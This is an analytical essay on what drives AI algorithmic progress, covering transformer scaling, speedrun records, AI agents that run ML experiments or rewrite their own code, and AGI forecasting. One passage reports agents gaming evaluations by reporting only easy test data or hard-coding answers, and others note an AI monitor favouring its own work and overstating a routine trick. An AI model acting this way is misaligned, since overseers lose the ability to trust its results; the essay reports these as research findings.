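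Four of these changes came into use after 2017. If their gains multiplied, they would make a transformer 3.55 times as efficient. When the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Multiplying the gains of separate improvements can therefore greatly exaggerate their combined benefit. In terms of the NK model, the parts of a training recipe interact, so the quality of a recipe depends partly on how well its parts suit one another.

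Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the researchers accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

### A gain that grows with compute

Much of the rest seems to come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained both at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because some of the text is unpredictable for any model. What remained followed a simple formula, in which C is compute and A and α are constants for each type of network:

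loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The larger α is, the more a model benefits from extra compute. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the four older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components help by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. By these figures, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9.

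The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 makes it about 77 times as efficient. Extending them to 2023 budgets, around 10²² operations, makes even a transformer with the older components 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

A second improvement also grows with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, so each would increase about 3.2 times. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this better balance had increased compute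 efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023, assuming that developers had been following the earlier advice.

Everything else they included gave 2.6-fold, partly from mixture-of-experts designs, which they put at about twofold based on other studies. The total is about 3,360-fold. It would be misleading to divide 352 by 3,360 and credit transformers with a tenth of the progress, because the gains multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A logarithm to base 2 counts how many times the efficiency doubled:

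| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

One change of design produced the 8.5 doublings, but not all at once. At the scale of the smallest experiments, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gave about a sixfold gain, or 2.6 doublings. The other 5.9 doublings appear only when developers use far more compute.

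This also makes the measured pace of progress depend on the starting point. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer by the same method every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency gain appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments used very little compute. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips, and the LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Anson Ho, lead researcher on the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the result plausible but not conclusive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes extending the curves this far as "heroically extrapolating" and suggests repeating the experiment with more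 compute.

Small errors in the slopes matter a lot over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Transformers and better balancing still accounted for most of it, so the ranking of contributions is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

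The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM against a standard transformer in 672 training runs, with models of up to seven billion parameters. The redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget they tried. The compute needed for its core operation grows more slowly as the text gets longer, which leaves more for the rest of the network.

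The redesign drew on several years of hindsight, and it alternates its memory layers with simpler ones, a practice borrowed from the transformer. Even so, it suggests that more than one design could have done the transformer's job. If so, researchers needed to find only one of several workable designs.

Mixture-of-experts may also have contributed more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage also grows with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and 20-fold in the other. If the right figure is sevenfold instead of twofold, the transformer's share falls from 72% to 63%, the record contains three large ideas instead of two, and the total rises to nearly 12,000-fold, much closer to the original 22,000.

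### Seventy-seven records on one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what progress looks like after the large idea is in place. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record cut the time by 4% to 5%.

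In an April 2026 analysis, METR classified every record by the depth and origin of its idea. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about a 21-fold improvement. Deep ideas and breakthroughs accounted for only a further 1.5-fold or so. Measured in doublings, the shallow and moderate ideas supplied nearly nine-tenths of the progress.

Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold improvement, ideas they adapted gave a 3.0-fold improvement, and ideas they invented gave a 1.6-fold improvement. In the first 20 records, contributors were mostly catching up with published research, and only one record was an invention. After that, a third of the records were inventions.

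That one early invention was an optimiser called Muon, which developers later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so its effect on this contest understates its importance. A change labelled "shallow" can also depend on difficult work done elsewhere. One record ran 30% faster because the contributor switched to FlexAttention, new and sophisticated software that somebody else had written.

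*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the contributors, shows how small the steps can be. The record had stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and many people thought progress had run out. Then 16 changes, each saving between half a second and four seconds, brought it down to two minutes and 20 seconds. One contributor removed part of a layer. Another change involved a list of 64 numbers. The program ran faster with 56 or 72, for reasons nobody fully understood. The contributor who wrote the account didn't work in AI, and advises people to test many ideas instead of trying to predict which will be good.

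All this fits the accumulation view well, but the contest favours it in two ways. It began with a transformer, so nobody could win by inventing one, and its fixed small scale hides any idea that pays off only in large models. Many of its tricks may also fail at larger scale. METR warns that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may differ from what matters above 100 billion, and that the records don't show how many failed attempts lie behind them. (Four records also credit AI agents, alongside human partners.)

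Developers of larger models have to check whether small gains last at larger sizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to do this, for a language model that uses 23 billion parameters at a time. The model's developers tested each proposed change on a range of smaller models, from about 300 million to six billion parameters, and accepted it only if it reliably saved compute across the sizes. This filters out changes whose benefits shrink as models grow, but it could also reject an idea that only starts to help above six billion parameters.

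### Byrnes's breakdown and Amodei's multipliers

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that "algorithmic progress" covers five different things:

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The learning algorithm itself | The transformer, then perhaps 10-fold since 2018 |
| Handling much longer texts | Probably very important, but he gives no figure |
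| Fitting the software to the chips | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Important for performance on tasks, but he gives no overall figure |
| New kinds of training, tools and inputs | Important, but efficiency doesn't measure it |

A tenfold gain in eight years means efficiency rose by about a third each year. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much higher figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, many of around 1.2, some of around 2 and a few of around 10, and guessed that together they now raised efficiency about fourfold a year.

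Byrnes thinks this implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds unbelievable. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys many more chips, and finds that the larger system reaches only 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they make it 1.5 times as efficient. Anyone who counts that gain and also counts the new chips at 60% has counted the engineers' work twice.

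Published figures support part of this. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025, and the share of the chips' maximum speed they used varied by less than a factor of two. A lot of clever engineering apparently went into keeping that share from falling.

Other commenters objected that Amodei meant the current rate, not the average over seven years. Amodei also cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the gain over the five years would be about 120-fold, which is far below 3,000 but well above Byrnes's 10.

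Amodei can see unpublished methods, while Byrnes admits he has no experience training LLMs. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after commenters listed techniques he had missed. The public evidence can't settle the dispute, because the companies don't publish their multipliers.

Byrnes cares about the answer because it bears on an older debate. One view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data, hardware and current paradigm allow. The other is that thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to an enormous difference. Byrnes thinks the record of LLMs mildly supports the first view. If a new paradigm also had few efficiency gains left to find, its first good version would already be close to its best.

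### What efficiency figures miss

Training data have also improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and newer data gave a 12-fold gain. In 2019 the data were web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could filter a much larger part of the web with a program trained to predict which pages would help a model.

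Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han report a combined rate of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains overlap, as do those from the components of the transformer.

They also caution against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing failures that never occur in small models. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from worse text.

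Improvements in training data fit the accumulation view better than improvements in model design do, because people improve data one source or filter at a time and can test each step. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than designs that help mainly at large scale.

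Loss also doesn't measure the effects of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. In 2024 companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, mainly on problems with checkable answers. Amodei treats this as a change in what developers scale up, separate from the fourfold yearly gain. Forethought thinks it probably produced the largest single improvement in performance of recent years. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. However, they also use more compute for each answer.

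Reinforcement learning was decades old by then. It became useful for LLMs partly because, as Millidge points out, the models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. A model learns very little from attempts that all fail. If it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success less than 10% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same number of attempts will produce about ten successes. Better data and larger models raised that chance gradually, until reinforcement learning suddenly became useful.

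### One large idea, then scale

People who hold the single-discovery view can point to the 352-fold gain from transformers. It would have taken 33 improvements of 1.2-fold each to get the same gain from the LSTM, even if they multiplied fully. The four newer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of 1.33-fold.

But the transformer doesn't fit that view, in which people must find the right method before most of the benefit appears. LSTMs were already useful, and Google was using them for translation in 2016. Attention, the transformer's central component, had also improved those older networks before anyone built a model around it, so each stage brought some of the benefit.

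The accumulation view explains most years better. Between large ideas, researchers improve data, settings and software, and many of these gains last. However, a short record can easily miss rare jumps. Someone who studies only the years since 2018 will probably find mostly small steps, because the largest step came just before.

Neither view quite describes a single idea that becomes more valuable as people spend more on it. The accumulation view attributes continued progress to new improvements, but with such an idea, much of the progress comes from buying more chips and would slow if people stopped, even with just as many researchers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they allow for hardware.

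On the single-discovery view, most of the benefit should arrive soon after the discovery. But a discovery whose value grows with scale might attract little attention at first. The transformer gave about a sixfold gain in the smallest experiments, and a future method could even do worse than existing ones until someone tried it on a large model. Researchers may therefore have already tested and rejected the missing idea.

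Forethought points out that such an idea would also get harder to overlook as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would probably notice. The date of a discovery therefore depends partly on how fast compute grows. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be an exception, because he expects it to need very little compute.

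## AI systems that search for better AI

Until recently, people did almost all the searching behind this record. AI agents now do some of it, and their logs include the failed attempts that a list of records leaves out. If agents can also make hard discoveries, then even on the single-discovery view, progress doesn't have to wait for a person to have the right idea.

### Seven hundred experiments in two days

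In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent experiment on a small language model without supervision. Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy autoresearch explained* describes the loop. The agent reads a person's instructions and the 630-line program that trains the model. It edits the program, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the score, a form of loss. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. This is the same hill climbing as in the 100-switch lock example, except that an LLM chooses which change to try.

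Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, as Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). Karpathy then applied those changes to a larger model. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026). This is a reduction of 11%, or an average of about 0.6% per change.

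gu-log makes much of the fact that the gains added up. But the agent had tested each edit on top of the ones it had already kept, so on the small model they could hardly have done otherwise. It is more informative that they also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

Some critics said Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that AI companies have used for years. AutoML systems mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary methods. Karpathy replied that an LLM can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. For a second round, he told the agent to take ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun, and training time fell to 1.65 hours, partly because the agent added new components to the network. This kind of guidance works only while there are good ideas for the agent to read about.

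Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use the method anyway, with many agents testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models. He thinks it will work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

### How agents run out of ideas

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger trial. One agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun where the aim is to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. Contestants can change little besides the optimiser, the training settings and the network's starting values. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

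The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but most of the underlying ideas came from people. Claude took one of its most useful components from a contributor's public code. In one round, the company accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

The agents also sometimes tried a new optimiser without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. Prime Intellect suspects that some of those ideas deserved a longer trial. The same mistake could seriously hinder a search for a new paradigm. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, and they regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

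Agents working on scientific problems narrowed their search in a similar way. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight powerful chips and 12 hours for each run. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average. Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering, though Claude repeatedly described a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. The agents began with varied ideas, but once something worked, they tended to spend the rest of the run adjusting its settings.

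Better instructions raised Claude's average improvement to 20.1%. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to review the literature, to behave like a "crazy research scientist" who despises tuning, and to check every hour whether their experiments were still creative. On a task about electrical power grids, Claude rebuilt the training around the laws that govern electric circuits and cut the error by 91%, compared with 64% before. The language model was the same, so the earlier narrowing was at least partly a default behavior and not a limit of its ability.

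Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, trace the habit to agents' accumulated history. As a session went on, an agent's typical edit shrank from about 100 lines to a few. In one task, agents had to make a program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated chip. Agents working alone produced nothing new in 532 of 763 turns, nearly always because they had concluded that they could get no further. One reported reaching the "practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, but a team of agents later got the program down to 1,077.

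That team had periodically thrown away all its notes, conversations and earlier versions, and started again from its best program. In another experiment, on a programming contest, the researchers compared restarting a stalled team this way with letting it carry on. Restarting raised its score by 9.2% in the next round, while carrying on raised it by 1.4% and cost more. But the benefit shrank with repetition. In the main runs on that contest, three successive restarts brought gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%.

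The chip task shows how a restart can help. A team was stuck at about 1,200 cycles. After the restart, one agent tried a much larger change, which slowed the program to 1,409 cycles. Its second attempt only matched the starting point. Then it used a trick from another agent and reached 1,136. Strict hill climbing can't cross a valley like this, because it rejects any change that makes the program slower.

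So a flat score may mean only that the AI systems have stopped trying large changes. These restarts make bigger changes to an existing design more likely, but they always begin with the best program so far, so they don't prompt a search for unrelated designs.

### When hill climbing is enough

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All the agents used the same language model and could run 100 experiments per attempt, so the differences came from their search strategies. Scores show improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results. The hill climber from autoresearch averaged 0.192. The best agent averaged 0.193 using tree search, which keeps several lines of work open and returns to the most promising one. An evolutionary method averaged 0.151.

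Hill climbing and tree search did well on different tasks. Tree search gained 0.113 on one image task where hill climbing gained 0.003, but it gained nothing on a privacy task where hill climbing gained 0.054. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, which climbs until it stalls and then explores several branches. It averaged 0.208, slightly ahead of the other six. When they sorted the tasks by how often a small edit helped, the plain hill climber ranked first of the seven on tasks where small edits often helped and sixth where they rarely did. These results are only suggestive, because the new agent's lead is small and the researchers sorted the tasks after the experiment.

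If hill climbing does about as well as broader searches, small improvements to existing methods are probably easy to find. This fits the accumulation view, but each task started from a working method, and a single test took at most 40 minutes on one chip. The results therefore apply to methods similar to existing ones and can't show whether a very different method would work much better.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

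An agent is a program, so agents can also search for better agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that does this with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs for a set of research tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code and runs the new version on the same tasks. The system keeps the new version only if it scores higher on data that the inner agent couldn't see.

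AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A version engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

AIDE² kept the language models inside the agents the same and changed only the surrounding code that controls the search, the memory and the prompts. The final agent chooses among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different one on its best solution. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history. Both features address the kind of stalling that Tan and colleagues found, although AIDE² was given no description of that problem.

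Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put an agent from partway through the run in charge of the outer loop three times, and the engineers' version three times. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. They call the test inconclusive because the results varied a lot and more runs would have been too expensive.

### What a small improvement costs

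In July 2026 METR compared the cost of agents with the cost of people. Based on interviews with two leading speedrun contributors, it estimated that a 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 should buy a 4% speed-up from people. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover both the model and the chips. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

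On small budgets, the agents were better value than people because they found their few improvements early. People caught up at a budget of at most $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer said the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", though one reorganisation of how the program loads data stood out as a good idea. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth 50% to 60% of the agents' speed-up.

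These figures are rough. Opus 4.8 is better value only up to $120 if people need just $1,000 for a 1% speed-up, but up to $14,400 if they need $10,000. METR also thinks its agents wasted a lot of money on unnecessary experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that newer models could change these results, and companies have released several since July.

METR also found that changes contributors had invented took about eight times as much effort per 1% gained as changes they had copied. An agent good at copying and combining may therefore do well in a field with many untried ideas, then slow down as it uses them up.

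### Proofs that nobody had found

AI's mathematical results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with what these experiments alone suggest, which is that AI can improve what people have invented but can't invent much itself.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. According to the conjecture, telling these two groups apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A proof needs a construction that turns problems already known to be hard into such puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who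 had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

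According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made an essential suggestion for a later part of the proof. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a person and an AI can discover together than of what an AI can discover alone.

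The proof is also far from compact. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). A much shorter proof may exist, but the first solution to a hard problem needn't be the simplest. So even if general intelligence has a compact core, AI might first find a sprawling method that works but nobody understands.

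### Whether a learning method is as easy to check

With a proof checker, an AI can succeed even if almost all its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a correct proof. After 30,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker will identify it without anyone reading the others. A test that wrongly passes 1% of failures is much less useful, because 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 false successes for each real one. Even with a proof checker, people still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

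Checking also lets an AI store each smaller result it proves and build on it, as Simon's watchmaker Hora built watches from sub-assemblies. But a smaller result can be true and still be useless for the main proof, and no score rises steadily as the proof gets closer, so the AI needs good judgement about what to try next. Its success with such problems suggests that it can sometimes find an answer even when there is little partial credit along the way.

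Researchers have no comparable checker for a new learning method, so they have to train a model with it and measure how well the model does. Byrnes estimates that training his brain-like AGI would take ten data-centre chips about 23 days, or 5,500 chip-hours. Prime Intellect used about 14,000 chip-hours in its two weeks, enough for two such runs. Many organisations could therefore afford to test a finished design, but very few could afford to reach one by testing many small changes at full size, because each test would use as much chip time as 66,000 of autoresearch's five-minute experiments. If the method worked only at the scale of today's leading LLMs, a single test could cost millions of dollars.

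Small tests need less compute but can mislead. The transformer, for example, had only a modest advantage in small experiments. A method that learns unusually well from a few examples should be easier to recognise, because a short experiment could show its main advantage. A method whose advantage is that it keeps learning on the job for months might take months to test.

Agents can also cheat on a loosely defined test. In a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, agents gamed five of 12 tasks. Some reported results for only the easiest part of the test data, and some wrote the final answers directly into their programs. The researchers then kept the test data away from the agents and had separate AI systems score and audit the work. The auditors found no further cheating. These safeguards protect a measure that someone has already chosen, but there is no agreed measure of general intelligence.

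### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Those models' judgments may be biased. When Prime Intellect used Claude to monitor its two agents, Claude tended to overvalue its own work and undervalue the other agent's. The 26% is also a share of work, not of progress, and could be mostly tuning and engineering. If Claude had done this work without taking any human time, and people had spent the time saved on the rest, research would have gone about 35% faster.

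AI also helps with work that people lead, so its total effect could be larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. METR warns elsewhere that more code doesn't translate directly into more research. It also cites an Anthropic survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Four of the 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software.

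### Who has to have the idea

Even if LLMs can't be developed into general intelligence, they could still find a design that works. A system can prove theorems or invent algorithms without being able to run a company. So someone can accept everything Byrnes says about the limits of LLMs and still expect the missing method to be found soon, because AI could search for it.

Byrnes replies that AI is one research tool among others. PyTorch also saves researchers a great deal of time, but they still have to supply the ideas. If coming up with ideas is 60% of the work of finding a new paradigm, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the search only about 1.7 times as fast. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen doubts that automating the rest of AI research would even double the rate of new ideas.

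That limit disappears if AI can also supply the ideas, and the new construction in the Unique Games proof suggests that it sometimes can. No programming library has done anything similar. To maintain his reply, Byrnes now also has to claim that this kind of invention won't carry over from mathematics to learning algorithms.

It might not, because mathematicians had stated exactly what they wanted to prove, while nobody can write down exactly what the missing method should do. But researchers could give AI a narrower target, such as Benson-Tilsen's own test of matching the LLMs of late 2024 with 1/300 of the training data. That test is precise enough for agents to work on, though each serious attempt would take a lot of compute. Researchers could also repeat Prime Intellect's novelty-only round with the models of late 2026. The agents that failed it in the spring predate the systems that proved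 these theorems, so a second failure would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view than the first.

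## Forecasting a single discovery of unknown difficulty

If general intelligence depends on one missing method, test scores may not indicate that somebody is about to find it. A forecaster then has little evidence except how long people have searched without success. That is enough for a rough forecast, but the result depends heavily on when the search began and what counts as searching.

### From a known rate to an unknown one

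The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the rate for the missing method is a constant 10% a year, spread evenly over each year. The chance that researchers find it within t years is then

1 − e^(−0.1t)

That gives a 63% chance of success within ten years. The median wait is 6.9 years, meaning they have an even chance of succeeding by then. If the rate is constant and known, past failure doesn't change the forecast, so after 50 years without success, the median wait from then on is still 6.9 years.

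But nobody knows the rate for a discovery like this, so each year without success is evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year, an average of 5.5%. Twenty years without success are six times as likely at the lower rate. The forecaster should therefore cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 14%, which lowers the average to 2.3%. After 50 years without success, the average falls to 1.1%.

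The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance of success for someone who has no idea of the rate and starts by treating every possible value as equally likely. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels. If a search has failed for T1 years, the chance that it will still not have succeeded by year T2 is very close to T1/T2.

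The same reasoning works for any estimated rate of the form α/T, where T is the length of the search so far and α is a constant. In each short period, the chance of continued failure shrinks by α times the proportional growth in T. Adding up these reductions gives the Pareto rule:

chance of success by T2, given failure up to T1 = 1 − (T1/T2)^α

The constant α determines the chance of success with each doubling of the search. When α is 1, as in Laplace's case, that chance is 50%, whether the search grows from one year to two or from 50 to 100. It is 29% if α is 0.5 and 75% if α is 2.

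### Forecasting when the path becomes clear

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed the Pareto rule for AI in *Predicting AGI*. They justified it partly with Laplace's reasoning. They also argued that a forecaster who knows nothing about the scale of a problem has no reason to think in years rather than centuries, so the answer should depend only on the ratio of T2 to T1.

The rule always allows some chance of success tomorrow, even when the problem is clearly far from solved. Fallenstein and Mennen got around this by forecasting an earlier event, when researchers know how far they have left to go. In a passage reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper*, they compare this to a plane "taxiing to the runway" before it takes off. People still disagree about whether AI has reached that point. Clark assumes in forecasting that the remaining path is fairly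 clear, while Byrnes thinks most of the field is on the wrong path.

They also concluded that a Pareto forecast gives people more reason to prepare for early success than a bell curve with the same median. In 2013, 57 years after the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI, the rule with α = 1 gave a median wait of 57 years and a 15% chance of success within ten. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about a 1% chance within ten.

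In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested an alternative in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The forecaster estimates the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, x, and the most it could take, y. The forecaster then assumes that the solution is equally likely to come in each doubling of total effort between x and y, so the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

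If x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is ten million, each tenfold increase has a 25% chance of containing the answer. If the first 100,000 researcher-years produce nothing, only two tenfold increases remain, each with a 50% chance. The chance that the next doubling of effort finds the answer rises from 7.5% at the start to 15% at 100,000 researcher-years and 30% at a million. Under the Pareto rule, this chance would stay the same because the rule has no upper limit.

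An upper limit makes sense if there is a slow method that is sure to work. Repeating evolution on a computer might be such a method for AGI, but estimates of the compute this would take differ by at least ten orders of magnitude.

### Davidson's forecast from 2021

Laplace's rule gives absurd answers when applied to AI from the field's beginning. Using it, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 would have estimated a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

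Tom Davidson tried to fix this in 2021 in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. The forecast has four inputs:

| Input | What it controls | Main choice |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success in the first year, before any failures | 1 in 300 |
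| Virtual successes | How slowly failure lowers that estimate | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 |
| Trial | What counts as one attempt | A year, or a 1% increase in total research or in compute |

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the estimate is 1 in 200 with one virtual success but 1 in 110 with ten, because more virtual successes mean more confidence in the starting figure. When n is much larger than N, the formula is close to v/n, which is the Pareto rule again, with α equal to the number of virtual successes.

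When each year counted as one trial, Davidson's main assumptions gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Measuring trials by research effort gave 8%, and measuring them by compute gave 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which would mean more trials each year. Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

If we add the six years since 2020 as further failures and change nothing else, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI went from GPT-3 to proving famous conjectures in that time. The model leaves out such progress by design. Davidson was asking what somebody should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI didn't exist yet. He meant the result to be a starting point that other evidence could change.

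Someone who thinks LLMs are no closer to AGI than earlier systems might accept the lower figure, but for anyone who thinks LLMs are partial progress toward AGI, the model leaves out the most important evidence.

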